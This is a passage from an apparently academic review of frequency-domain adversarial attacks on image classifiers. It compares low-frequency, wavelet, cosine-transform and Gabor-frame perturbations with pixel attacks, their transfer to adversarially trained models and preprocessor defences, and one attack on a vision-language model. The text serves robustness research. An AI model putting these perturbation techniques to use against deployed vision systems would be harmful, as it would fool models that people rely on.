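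The targets were an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and the four best defences from the same contest. Each defence puts a different preprocessor in front of the adversarially trained network: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, shifting and rotation, or a median filter.

The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting, so a smaller search space alone does not explain its success. On the adversarially trained network, the low-frequency attack did better than the unrestricted attack after one step, but after ten steps it had an advantage only in the targeted case. On the undefended network, it did worse. The low-frequency attack fooled the two networks at about the same rate, while the unrestricted attack did much better on the undefended one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had removed much of the weakness outside the low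 frequencies but little of the weakness within them.

I find that conclusion plausible for the models they tested, a reader might say, but the ten-step result complicates it.

With ten steps, the unrestricted pixel attack matched the low-frequency attack. This suggests only that the low-frequency attack found the weakness sooner, not that it found one the pixel attack could not reach.

The preprocessors produced a wider gap. Sharma and colleagues made the perturbations on the bare network and then tried them on the network with its preprocessor. Low-frequency perturbations did far better than unrestricted ones, and the contest's winning defence, the denoiser, gave no protection against them. But neither attack took the preprocessor into account, so the experiment shows that low-frequency perturbations survive an unknown preprocessor well. It leaves open how a pixel attack would do if the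 attacker computed the gradient through the preprocessor.

Transfer followed the same pattern. Across 20 source-target pairs, low-frequency perturbations fooled defended models more often than unrestricted perturbations did, although neither kind succeeded in targeted attacks. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not improve transfer between undefended models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all networks are most sensitive to the same low frequencies, since transfer between undefended models should then have improved too.

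The effect also disappears on small images. When Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, they succeeded 54.6% of the time using all 32 frequencies in each direction, 37.0% using the lowest eight and 26.5% using the lowest four. They suggest that images this small don't have a rich enough range of frequencies.

Wavelet results also indicate that frequency attacks add little to pixel attacks on undefended models. In *WaveTransform*, Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) changed the wavelet bands of CIFAR-10 images within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 94.38% to 3.11% when they changed only the coarse band, to 1.03% with only the detail bands, and to 0.16% with all of them. PGD with almost the same budget reduced accuracy to 0.06%. The results of the two attacks differed substantially only when a defence smoothed the network's early filters.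 This restored about 30% accuracy under PGD but none under the wavelet attack. Anshumaan and colleagues don't make clear whether they reran each attack against the smoothed network.

The best numbers comparing defended and undefended models come from Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*. They built perturbations on one undefended ImageNet network and tested them on six others. Their frequency attack changes cosine coefficients, limiting each change according to how easily people see it. They tuned the attack until its average success over the six models roughly matched that of a pixel attack with an L-infinity budget of 14/255. The table gives average success rates, in percent, separately for the three undefended and the three adversarially trained targets. The "varied-input" attack computes its gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image.

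| Underlying attack | Undefended, pixels | Undefended, frequencies | Adversarially trained, pixels | Adversarially trained, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 33.5 | 28.4 | 22.0 | 31.2 |
| Momentum | 49.2 | 42.3 | 28.0 | 36.7 |
| Varied-input | 66.9 | 55.2 | 32.1 | 45.8 |

In the one-step case, the order of the two groups reverses, and the adversarially trained models become the easier targets. A developer who tested only with the pixel attack would have judged them safer. This supports the view, but the attacks differ in more than frequency. The frequency attack has no pixel limit, and it follows the gradient itself, while the pixel attack uses only the gradient's signs. The frequency attack's limits also restrict the perturbation at the frequencies people see best, which makes it hard to attribute the result to low frequencies alone.

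### Can people see the change?

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, object that people easily notice low-frequency perturbations even when the norm is small. Sharma and colleagues had acknowledged that their low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255, although a standing woman in one image was still recognizable. They saw this visibility as a fault in the L-infinity norm.

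Deng and Karam's alternative gives each frequency its own limit. They divide the picture into 8×8-pixel blocks, transform each block into 64 cosine coefficients, and cap the change to each coefficient using a model of human contrast sensitivity for a viewer 60 centimetres from the screen. The caps range from 6.32, at a fairly low frequency, to 68.78, at the highest. They use these caps to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The table shows the percentage of 50,000 ImageNet photographs on which it changed a network's answer. The baseline is a universal pixel attack with an L-infinity budget of 10/255.

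| Network | Pixels | Middle frequencies | Middle and high | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 93.5 |
| ResNet152 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| Inception3 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 71.3 | 82.7 |

Frequency perturbations also transferred better between models. A pixel perturbation made on ResNet152 fooled four other networks 52% of the time on average, while one made from middle and high frequencies fooled them 71% of the time. On a defended VGG16, the pixel attack reduced accuracy from 66.3% to 62.5%, and the all-frequency attack reduced it to 51.1%. Neither frequency attack put special emphasis on low frequencies, which weakens the idea that models' shared weaknesses lie there.

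The comparison does not match the size of the pixel changes, however. Deng and Karam place no direct limit on how much a pixel can change. If every coefficient reached its cap, the root-mean-square change would be about 23.5 brightness steps per pixel, while the baseline cannot exceed 10. The actual perturbations are smaller, since many high-frequency coefficients stay below their caps. Still, part of the extra success may come from larger changes in places where people are slow to notice them.

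Deng and Karam judge visibility from their model and from sample pictures. Wang and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate images from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost no visible distortion). The momentum attack scored 2.12 in its pixel form and 3.80 in its frequency form, at about the same success rate. When they shrank the pixel attacks until the images matched on an automatic quality score, the frequency attacks succeeded 10.1 to 13.1 percentage points more often. Pixel attacks with a visibility limit for each pixel gained 1.9 to 4.5 points over the same kind of baseline, so visibility limits seem to help more when the attacker applies them to frequencies.

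A more recent method fits the limit to each picture. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda of Doshisha University published Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP) in December 2025. According to the university's announcement, *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients and then reshapes its cosine spectrum to follow that of the image. A picture of coarse fabric, for example, receives noise with the same balance of low and high frequencies as the fabric. The university reports that the perturbations look more natural than those of earlier methods, fool a wide range of networks, and survive JPEG compression and blurring better. The announcement gives no success rates or perturbation budgets. One of its measures, the similarity between the spectra of the noise and the image, is very close to what the method enforces, so a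 high score is expected.

### Random changes to the spectrum

Frequencies can also guide the search while the size limit stays in pixels. In the spectrum simulation attack, which Long and colleagues introduced in 2022, the attacker makes several copies of the current image, multiplies each copy's cosine coefficients by random factors, and averages the gradients:

$$\bar g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\delta L\big(f(T^{-1}(m_i\odot T(x+\delta))),\,y\big)$$

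Here $T$ is the cosine transform, $m_i$ is the $i$-th set of random factors, and $\odot$ multiplies coefficient by coefficient. The attacker then takes an ordinary step along $\bar g$.

Randomly changing an image's spectrum before passing it to the network in effect creates a slightly different classifier, so averaging the gradients from many such changes is somewhat like averaging over many related models. Suppose that each gradient has a part of length 3 that is specific to one altered copy and points in an unrelated direction each time, and a part of length 1 that is shared by all copies and would also raise the loss on other networks. After averaging 20 copies, the shared part still has length 1, while the specific part has shrunk to about 0.67. Real gradients are not this independent, but the example shows why the averaged direction should transfer better. The final perturbation still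 obeys the pixel limit, so any gain in transfer comes from a more efficient search.

### An attack with a Gabor-frame budget

Kouni and colleagues object that most earlier frequency attacks search for perturbations in the frequency domain but limit their size in pixel space, so the limit does not account for the structure the search relies on. They instead measure perturbation size with a norm based on a Gabor frame.

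A basis describes a row of $n$ pixels with exactly $n$ patterns. A frame has more patterns than it needs, and they overlap. In a Gabor frame, each pattern is a smooth window $g$ shifted to some position and multiplied by a wave:

$$\psi_{k,p}(j)=e^{2\pi i\beta pj/n}\,g(j-\alpha k)$$

Here $j$ indexes the pixels, $k$ sets the position and $p$ sets the frequency, while $\alpha$ is the spacing between positions and $\beta$ is the spacing between frequencies. A short window makes each pattern local, like a wavelet. For colour images, Kouni and colleagues apply the frame to the rows and columns of each channel.

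Let the matrix $\Psi$ hold all the patterns, so that $c=\Psi\delta$ lists the coefficients of a perturbation. The new norm is $\sqrt{c^*Wc}$, where $c^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $c$ and $W$ gives each pattern a positive weight. Patterns that overlap heavily with the rest get a smaller weight, which stops redundant patterns from dominating the total. In terms of pixels, the attacker may use any perturbation in the set

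$$\mathcal C=\{\delta:\ \delta^TM\delta\le\epsilon^2\},\qquad M=\Psi^*W\Psi$$

This set is an ellipsoid, an L2 ball stretched in some directions and squashed in others.

The attack is a form of PGD inside the ellipsoid. At each step the attacker multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $M$ (strictly, of its real part), which favours the directions where the norm allows larger perturbations. If the new perturbation $\delta$ lies outside the ellipsoid, the projection replaces it with $(I+2\lambda M)^{-1}\delta$, where $\lambda$ is chosen to put the result exactly on the boundary. Along an axis where $M$ has the value $\mu$, this divides the perturbation by $1+2\lambda\mu$, so it shrinks most where $\mu$ is largest. Kouni and colleagues prove that the result is the nearest point of the ellipsoid. Their proof covers only the projection, and the search for the highest loss is still approximate,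 as in ordinary PGD.

They tested the attack on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in a hundred classes. The targets were undefended networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and defended models from RobustBench, some with defences more elaborate than adversarial training. The baselines were Auto-attack on pixels and a PGD attack on Fourier frequencies, both with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. The Gabor attack and Auto-attack succeeded almost equally often on the model the attacker used, but differed in how often they transferred to other models. The table gives the average transfer success rates in percent.

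| Attack | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, undefended | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 74.5 | 63.4 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| Auto-attack | 33.6 | 30.9 | 90.1 | 44.4 |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8 | 32.1 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Gabor frame, doubled budget | 75.4 | 63.5 | 96.9 | 83.8 |
| Auto-attack, doubled budget | 44.0 | 41.6 | 89.6 | 64.9 |
| Fourier PGD, doubled budget | 42.7 | 39.7 | 77.6 | 58.5 |

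The gains are large, but they depend on how Kouni and colleagues matched the budgets. They multiply the pixel budget by a factor

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi e}}\,\big(\pi n\det M\big)^{1/2n}$$

which gives the ellipsoid the same volume as the set of perturbations open to the pixel attacks. Equal volume does not mean equal pixel changes. In two dimensions, a square that reaches 1 in each direction has an area of 4, and an ellipse with the same area whose long axis is ten times its short one reaches 3.57. With more dimensions the mismatch grows even for a round set. One channel of an ImageNet picture has 50,176 numbers, and a ball with the required volume has a radius of about 108 times $\epsilon$. At a budget of 4/255, that is enough to turn a single pixel from black to white, though if the attacker spread the change evenly, each pixel would move by less than two brightness steps. Kouni and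 colleagues give no value for $\eta$ and no pixel norms for the finished perturbations.

Their settings suggest that the ellipsoid is far from round. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to half the image width, which leaves only two frequencies at each position: no oscillation, and alternation between adjacent pixels. Their window is a single smooth hump as wide as the image. If shifted windows wrap around the edge, as is usual, the formula for $W$ gives every pattern the same weight, and the norm depends almost entirely on the slowest and fastest waves. For a row of 32 pixels, the ellipsoid is then over a thousand times longer in the middle frequencies than in overall brightness, so the budget, taken literally, barely limits changes at the middle frequencies.

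The transfer rates fit that reading. Doubling the budget changed the Gabor attack's rates by at most 1.3 percentage points, while Auto-attack gained 20.5 points on the defended CIFAR-100 models. The smaller budget was therefore probably not limiting the Gabor attack. However, Kouni and colleagues show sample images in which the Gabor perturbations preserve structural similarity better than the baselines do, which is evidence against gross distortion. They give no average over the test set and no ratings by human viewers.

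Kouni and colleagues assume the claim about "deeper vulnerabilities" and don't test it. Their experiments measure how often attacks succeed, not whether they fail on different images or depend on different features. The one comparison at equal pixel limits, between Fourier PGD and Auto-attack, offers the claim little support, since Fourier PGD transferred slightly better in two of eight cases and worse in the other six. Auto-attack is also a weak baseline for transfer because it is designed to measure the robustness of a known model, and they ran no pixel attack designed for transfer, such as the momentum method. As future work, they propose training models on perturbations from the ellipsoid, which could show whether the weakness is separate from the one that pixel training addresses.

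## The view that both find the same weakness

A sceptic can accept nearly all the success rates that supporters of spectral attacks report and still doubt, mostly on geometric grounds, that these attacks reveal a separate weakness. However an attacker designs a perturbation, the classifier receives changed pixel values. If a pixel attack could have made the same changes, the spectral attack is another way of exploiting a known weakness.

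### Rotating the axes

Let $T$ be an orthonormal transform, such as the cosine transform with the scaling factors given earlier. Orthonormal means that $T^TT=I$, so applying $T$ and then its transpose gives back the original image. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss in pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient in frequency coefficients is $Tg$. Two lines then settle the L2 case:

$$\|T\delta\|^2=\delta^TT^TT\,\delta=\|\delta\|^2$$

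$$T^T\Big(\epsilon\,\frac{Tg}{\|Tg\|}\Big)=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

The first line shows that a perturbation has the same L2 norm in pixels and in cosine coefficients, so an L2 budget allows the same perturbations in both. The second shows that the steepest step in cosine coefficients, converted back to pixels, is the steepest step in pixels. L2 PGD on cosine coefficients and L2 PGD on pixels therefore produce the same sequence of images when they start from the same point.

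The two attacks differ when the limit applies to the largest entry of the perturbation, because the steepest step then keeps only the signs of the gradient, according to *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022). *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) covers the case where the limit applies to the largest Fourier coefficient instead.

For a two-pixel image with gradient (3, 1), a limit of 1 per pixel gives the step (1, 1), which brightens both pixels equally. The Fourier coefficients of the gradient are the sum and difference of its entries, each divided by $\sqrt2$, or 2.83 and 1.41. A limit of 1 per coefficient gives the coefficients (1, 1), which change the first pixel by 1.41 and leave the second unchanged. With an L2 limit of 1, the pixel and Fourier attacks both give the pixel change (0.95, 0.32). So changing coordinates alone has no effect on the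 attack, which depends on the choice of norm.

### Searching a smaller set

Many spectral attacks also restrict the search, for example to low frequencies. If every perturbation they allow lies within the pixel budget, a pixel attack could use it too. The largest loss among the spectral perturbations therefore cannot exceed the largest loss within the pixel budget, for any classifier and any norm.

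For a linear classifier, the cost of the restriction has an exact formula. Suppose the classifier computes the score $w\cdot x-b$ and chooses its label by the sign. Let $m>0$ be the score of the image under attack, here called its margin. The attacker may use only perturbations in some subspace, and $P$ is the orthogonal projector that keeps the part of a vector inside that subspace and removes the rest. For an allowed perturbation, $P\delta=\delta$, so the new score is

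$$m+w\cdot\delta=m+(Pw)\cdot\delta\ \ge\ m-\|Pw\|\,\|\delta\|$$

The score reaches zero only if $\|\delta\|$ is at least $m/\|Pw\|$. The perturbation $\delta=-m\,Pw/\|Pw\|^2$ has exactly this size and brings the score to zero, so the bound is attainable. By Pythagoras,

$$\|w\|^2=\|Pw\|^2+\|(I-P)w\|^2$$

and therefore

$$\frac{m}{\|Pw\|}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\|w\|}$$

No subspace allows a smaller successful perturbation than the unrestricted pixel attack does. If $Pw=0$, no perturbation in the subspace succeeds at any size.

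As an example, let the image be a block of two by two pixels with margin 2 and weights

$$w=\begin{pmatrix}4.5&1.5\\1.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine coefficients of $w$ are 4 for overall brightness, 2 for top against bottom, 2 for left against right, and 1 for one diagonal against the other. Their squares add up to 25, so $\|w\|=5$.

| What the attacker may change | Length of the usable part of $w$ | Smallest successful L2 norm |
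|---|---|---|
| Anything | 5 | 0.40 |
| Overall brightness only | 4 | 0.50 |
| The three contrasts only | 3 | 0.67 |
| The diagonal contrast only | 1 | 2.00 |

The brightness attack darkens every pixel by 0.25, which lowers the score by 0.25 × 8 = 2. Under L2, it needs a perturbation 25% larger than the unrestricted attack does. Under an L-infinity limit, this lowest-frequency attack is the same as the best pixel attack, which also darkens every pixel equally because all the weights are positive.

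The same reasoning applies to perturbations of limited rank, even though they don't form a subspace (two rank-one matrices usually add up to a matrix of rank two). The matrix in the example has rank one, so a rank-one attack succeeds at 0.40, just as the unrestricted attack does. Real PGD perturbations are nearly low-rank, which fits the finding that low-rank attacks are only slightly weaker at equal L2 norm.

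### From a linear classifier to a network

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) extended this geometry to two-class classifiers with curved boundaries. They call a subspace adversarially viable if, for most images, it contains a substantial part of the gradient's direction. For classifiers whose gradient is strong and changes smoothly, they prove a minimum fooling rate that rises with the share of the gradient in the subspace. For classifiers whose score is a convex function of the image, they also prove a maximum, which reduces to the formula above when the classifier is linear. Neural networks are not convex in general, so this maximum doesn't apply to them, but the simpler argument about nested sets does.

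They checked the predicted minimum fooling rate on a small network that separated handwritten zeros from eights, using one-step gradient attacks in random subspaces. The measured rates stayed above it. They also computed gradient directions for 1,000 examples and found that one direction dominated. Perturbing other images along that direction fooled the classifier on a rapidly growing share of them as the budget increased. On this account, restricted attacks work because their subspaces contain enough of the gradient that PGD already follows.

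The theory also gives a baseline for judging low frequencies. A random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions holds about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's length. Guo, Frank and Weinberger's low-frequency block has 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would hold about one eighth, and an attacker confined to it would need perturbations about eight times larger. Their low-frequency perturbations were only about 58% larger than the unrestricted ones. If the linear approximation is roughly right, the block holds about 63% of the gradient's length, which makes low frequencies far more useful to an attacker than a random subspace of the same size, as supporters of frequency attacks say.

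*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measured the distance to the decision boundary of trained networks within cosine subspaces from low to high frequency, which is the equivalent of $m/\|Pw\|$. Different architectures showed similar trends on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10 the distances were nearly uniform across the spectrum, so there is little reason to expect a special weakness in any one frequency band on that dataset.

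### What the argument leaves open

The argument about nested sets depends on comparing the best perturbations on a known, fixed model within a shared budget. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

A pixel optimiser can miss the best perturbation. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, show that the search procedure matters, although their attacks are not spectral. They limited both the sum of the absolute changes to an image and the size of the largest change. Enforcing the limit on the largest change throughout the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping a finished perturbation. Both procedures respect the limit, so an evaluator who used only the weaker one could mistake a poor search for a robust model. When enforced throughout the search, the limit itself weakened the attacks only slightly.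 On undefended models, attacks with a cap of at most 32/255 kept a median of 97% of their success.

An attacker is most likely to miss solutions when it has no gradient. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions typically captures about 1/388 of the gradient's length. Given the 63% estimated above, a random direction in the low-frequency block captures about 1/77, roughly five times as much. This could explain much of the saving in queries without any separate weakness. *GSBA^K* (2025), a black-box attack, uses low frequencies this way, drawing its trial noise from 6.25% of the frequency components.

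A spectral budget can also allow perturbations that the pixel budget forbids, as some frequency limits do when they permit large pixel changes. Kouni and colleagues prove that every admissible perturbation in their Gabor frame comes from a perturbation in pixels, and that every pixel perturbation has a counterpart in the frame. The frame's extra, overlapping patterns therefore add no new perturbations, but they change how the attacker measures a perturbation's size, by a factor that depends on the frame. A pixel attacker with a large enough budget could produce the same images.

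Restricting the perturbation can help an attacker who doesn't know the target model. Suppose the attacker's own model has weights (4, 3, 0) and the target has weights (4, 0, 3). The best unrestricted perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 lowers the score on the attacker's model by 5 but on the target by only 3.2. If the attacker changes only the first coordinate, both scores fall by 4. The restricted attack is weaker on the attacker's model but transfers better, because it doesn't use the second coordinate, which has no effect on the target's score. An attacker who knew the target could still lower its score by 5 with an unrestricted pixel perturbation.

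Changes to the image before it reaches the model have a similar effect. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) examines perturbations meant to protect photographs of faces from recognition software. With one optimiser, a mean budget of 16/255 and the perturbation spread over the whole picture, a half-pixel shift reduced the effectiveness of high-frequency perturbations by 31.2 points and that of low-frequency ones by 0.4. The shift roughly averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels rapid alternation but hardly affects gradual shading. An attacker who perturbs pixels directly and expects the shift could also choose a slowly varying perturbation, but ordinary PGD does not take the shift into account.

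Adversarial training complicates the comparison further, because it uses only the perturbations that PGD finds. Suppose training removes the three contrast weights from the two-by-two example and leaves the brightness weight at 4. The classifier then responds only to brightness, so the brightness attack that still succeeds at 0.50 is also the best pixel attack. It would expose a gap in the defence that pixel attacks miss only if PGD kept failing to find that perturbation on the trained model. Training doesn't rule this out, since a model can become robust to PGD's usual perturbations while others in the same budget still work.

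### Do the experiments agree?

In *Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an attack that combines pixel and cosine gradients. At each step, it converts the cosine gradient back to pixels and computes the signs of both gradients. It first changes the pixels where the signs agree, then recomputes the gradient and changes the rest. They tested the addition on nine ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 images, five steps and a budget of 1/255. The table gives the average gain in success rate across the nine models.

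| Attack receiving the addition | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.19 |
| Iterative sign attack without momentum | 0.21 |
| Momentum | 1.14 |
| Varied-input | 5.71 |
| Smoothed-gradient | 18.89 |

The rotation argument predicts the result for PGD. With an orthonormal cosine transform, the converted frequency gradient is $T^TTg=g$, so its signs match those of the pixel gradient everywhere and adding it contributes nothing. On individual models, the change for PGD ranged from a loss of 0.23 points to a gain of 0.63.

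The larger gains need another explanation. The varied-input attack resizes and pads the image at random, and the smoothed-gradient attack blurs the gradient, so two gradients computed in the same round can differ for reasons unrelated to frequency. The second update also uses a fresh gradient, which gives the attack more computation per round. Jin and colleagues conclude that the two domains carry consistent information, but they don't report how often the signs agree. They report that against one of the nine networks at this budget, PGD succeeded on 86.75% of images, while the spectrum simulation attack, which randomly changes the image's frequencies as it searches, succeeded on only 24.02%. They left the spectrum simulation attack out of their main comparison because its inventors designed it for transfer.

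Wani, Suglia and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (February 2026). They used PGD in pixels, in low frequencies and in high frequencies, all with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, on 400 multiple-choice samples. After each sign step, the frequency versions filtered the perturbation into the chosen band and then clipped it to the pixel limit. Clipping can add some frequencies outside the band, but the bands stayed largely separate in the measured spectra.

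| Attack | Success rate | Samples out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD | 81.25% | 325 |
| Low-frequency PGD | 79.00% | 316 |
| High-frequency PGD | 82.25% | 329 |

With 400 samples, each rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the attacks. High-frequency PGD succeeded on four more samples than pixel PGD. A perfect pixel search would have found all of the high-frequency perturbations, so the pixel optimiser missed perturbations that work on at least four samples.

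Near-equal success rates give only limited support for a shared weakness, because Wani and colleagues don't report whether the attacks succeeded on the same samples. The two frequency attacks succeeded on 316 and 329 of the 400 samples, so both must have succeeded on at least 245. But if the attacks had succeeded independently, the expected overlap would be about 260, so the totals cannot distinguish one shared weakness from two unrelated ones. The model was also so fragile that random noise changed its answer about half the time, whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or mixed, which left the attacks little room to differ.

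This was not an ordinary classifier, and no recent study seems to have run the same three-way comparison on one. The transfer tests by Kouni and colleagues come close, since they gave Fourier PGD and Auto-attack the same pixel limit. Fourier PGD seldom transferred better, but it ran for only 20 steps. Some of Auto-attack's components may use more, so part of Fourier PGD's shortfall may reflect a shorter search.

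Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked classifiers in pixels, then removed the high frequencies from the attacked images and gradually restored them. On four undefended convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to around 40% and then fell to zero as the higher frequencies returned. The low-frequency parts of attacked and clean images had nearly the same effect, so the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. On three vision transformers, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower for attacked images than for clean ones. The pattern held on two other datasets and for three other attacks, including Auto-attack. The same pixel attack therefore exploited weaknesses in different frequency bands on different architectures, without being set to target those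 bands.

The filter removes part of the image as well as part of the perturbation, and an attack designed for one band might do more damage there than what is left of a pixel attack after filtering. Still, a result from Chen and colleagues bears on the worry about defences. Two adversarially trained networks began to classify attacked images less accurately than clean ones at low and middle frequencies, whereas the undefended versions began to do so at higher frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker had found that adversarially trained networks remain weak at these low and middle frequencies, and ordinary PGD reached them too.

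## The view that the weak frequencies depend on data and training

Chen and colleagues found that the same pixel attack does its damage in different frequency bands on different networks, so perhaps no band is weak in itself. A third group of researchers takes this view, holding that a classifier is weak at the frequencies it has learned to use, which depend on the training images and the training method. An attacker who follows the gradient perturbs those frequencies without having to choose them.

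For a linear classifier this is simple arithmetic. An L2 PGD step is the gradient rescaled, so the share of its energy that falls in a band $B$ is

$$\frac{\|P_Bw\|^2}{\|w\|^2}=\left(\frac{m/\|w\|}{m/\|P_Bw\|}\right)^2$$

where $P_B$ keeps only the part of $w$ inside the band. The right-hand side compares two distances to the decision boundary, one for an attacker free to change anything and one for an attacker confined to the band. In the earlier two-by-two example these distances were 0.40 and 0.50 for overall brightness, so an unrestricted attack puts 64% of its energy into brightness. The closer the boundary is within a band, the more of the attack goes there. For real networks, it takes experiments to find out where the boundary is close and why.

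### The conflict over CIFAR-10

By 2020 the published results seemed to contradict each other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images on an undefended network with four methods, including PGD. For each cosine coefficient $V$ they averaged the relative change between the original image $x_i$ and the attacked image $x_i'$:

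$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{V(x_i')-V(x_i)}{V(x_i)}\right|$$

All four attacks changed mostly the middle and high frequencies, so the researchers concluded that attackers target these. But Guo, Frank and Weinberger had already fooled networks with low-frequency perturbations, as had Sharma, Ding and Brubaker.

Part of the conflict comes from how the perturbation is measured. Photographs have large low-frequency coefficients and small high-frequency ones, so dividing the change in each coefficient by the coefficient itself exaggerates changes at high frequencies. If an attack changes a low-frequency coefficient of 20 and a high-frequency coefficient of 0.1 by 0.05 each, the relative changes are 0.25% and 50%. By this measure, noise spread evenly over all frequencies would look like a high-frequency attack.

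Their theoretical argument is no better. They prove that the absolute pixel changes add up to at least the change in the zero-frequency Fourier coefficient, and infer that an attacker who wants a small perturbation should avoid low frequencies. But the same bound holds at every frequency $k$, because every Fourier wave has absolute value 1 at every pixel:

$$|X_k-X_k'|=\Big|\sum_{n}(x_n-x_n')\,e^{-2\pi i kn/d}\Big|\le\sum_n|x_n-x_n'|$$

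The bound therefore gives an attacker no reason to prefer one frequency to another. The finding about CIFAR-10 nevertheless held up when others measured it differently, but it did not generalise to other images.

### The same tests on three datasets

Maiya and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with pictures 64 pixels square. They measured how strongly a network's top score responds to each cosine coefficient of a PGD perturbation. An undefended CIFAR-10 network responded mostly to higher frequencies, and adversarial training shifted the response to lower ones. On the other two datasets, the response was already in the low to middle range before adversarial training, which narrowed it further. The patterns were similar with a second architecture, with an L2 attack and with smaller copies of the images, so image size alone does not explain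 the difference between datasets. The published maps use an adjustment that stretches contrast, so they show where the response is larger but not by how much.

Maiya and colleagues obtained a firmer measure by dividing the spectrum into 64 frequencies and restricting PGD to one at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did more damage to the undefended model, and low-frequency attacks to the adversarially trained one. On the two ImageNet collections, adversarial training raised accuracy across the spectrum but did not change the overall pattern of weak and strong frequencies.

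They also tested which frequencies the networks need in order to learn. For each dataset they trained 36 models, randomly erasing part of one band from the training images, and then tested the models on ordinary images. Erasing 90% of the lowest quarter of the spectrum lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Erasing nearly all of the highest quarter made little or no difference on TinyImageNet or ImageNet. So the networks that depend most on low frequencies are also the ones whose undefended versions are weakest at low frequencies.

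The remaining experiments changed the attack used in adversarial training. In the grid of 64 models trained at one frequency each, every model resisted attacks at its own frequency. Models trained at middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks over a fairly broad range, while training at low frequencies gave narrower protection. In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues trained models on a weighted mixture:

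$$\delta=\lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{\text{low}})+(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{\text{high}})$$

Here $g_{\text{low}}$ and $g_{\text{high}}$ are the gradient filtered to the lower and upper halves of the spectrum. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, more weight on low frequencies increased robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images. At $\lambda=0.9$, however, robustness on ImageNet fell sharply. The suggested cause is neglect of the middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as the high frequencies lost weight, so a training mixture that protects an ImageNet model can leave a CIFAR-10 model vulnerable.

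### Measuring the distance to the boundary

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their frequencies, so comparing them cannot show that frequencies are the cause. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues therefore altered the frequencies within a dataset and kept the rest the same.

They call the distance to the boundary within a chosen subspace the margin. To get a profile across frequencies, they slide a small square block along the diagonal of the cosine transform and estimate the margin at each position with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. PGD is unsuitable here because it maximizes the loss within a fixed budget instead of finding the smallest successful change.

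The first test of the method used artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried information about the label. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.36 when the search could use all the others. It was 102 when the search was limited to three random dimensions that excluded the informative one. The network's decision boundary therefore depended almost entirely on the direction in which the classes differed.

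On ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. To test whether the images or the networks caused this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained new networks on "flipped" images, in which the lowest and highest cosine coefficients are swapped. The flip loses no information and preserves L2 distances. On both datasets, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. They would have stayed at the low frequencies if convolutional networks, the standard type of image network, were weak there by construction.

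The new profiles were not exact mirror images of the old ones, though, so the network itself probably has some influence. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reached 68.12% accuracy on flipped ImageNet, compared with 76.15% on ordinary ImageNet. Some of that gap may come from shorter training, since the run was stopped at epoch 68 of a planned 90 to save computing time.

CIFAR-10 was less suited to the flip because its margins were already nearly uniform, so the researchers filtered its training images instead, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 cosine coefficients. A network trained on the filtered images had large margins at high frequencies, as did a network trained first on full images and then on filtered ones for a few more epochs. The table gives accuracy in percent for three convolutional networks.

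| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained on full, tested on filtered | Trained on filtered, tested on full |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39 | 61.40 | 85.16 |
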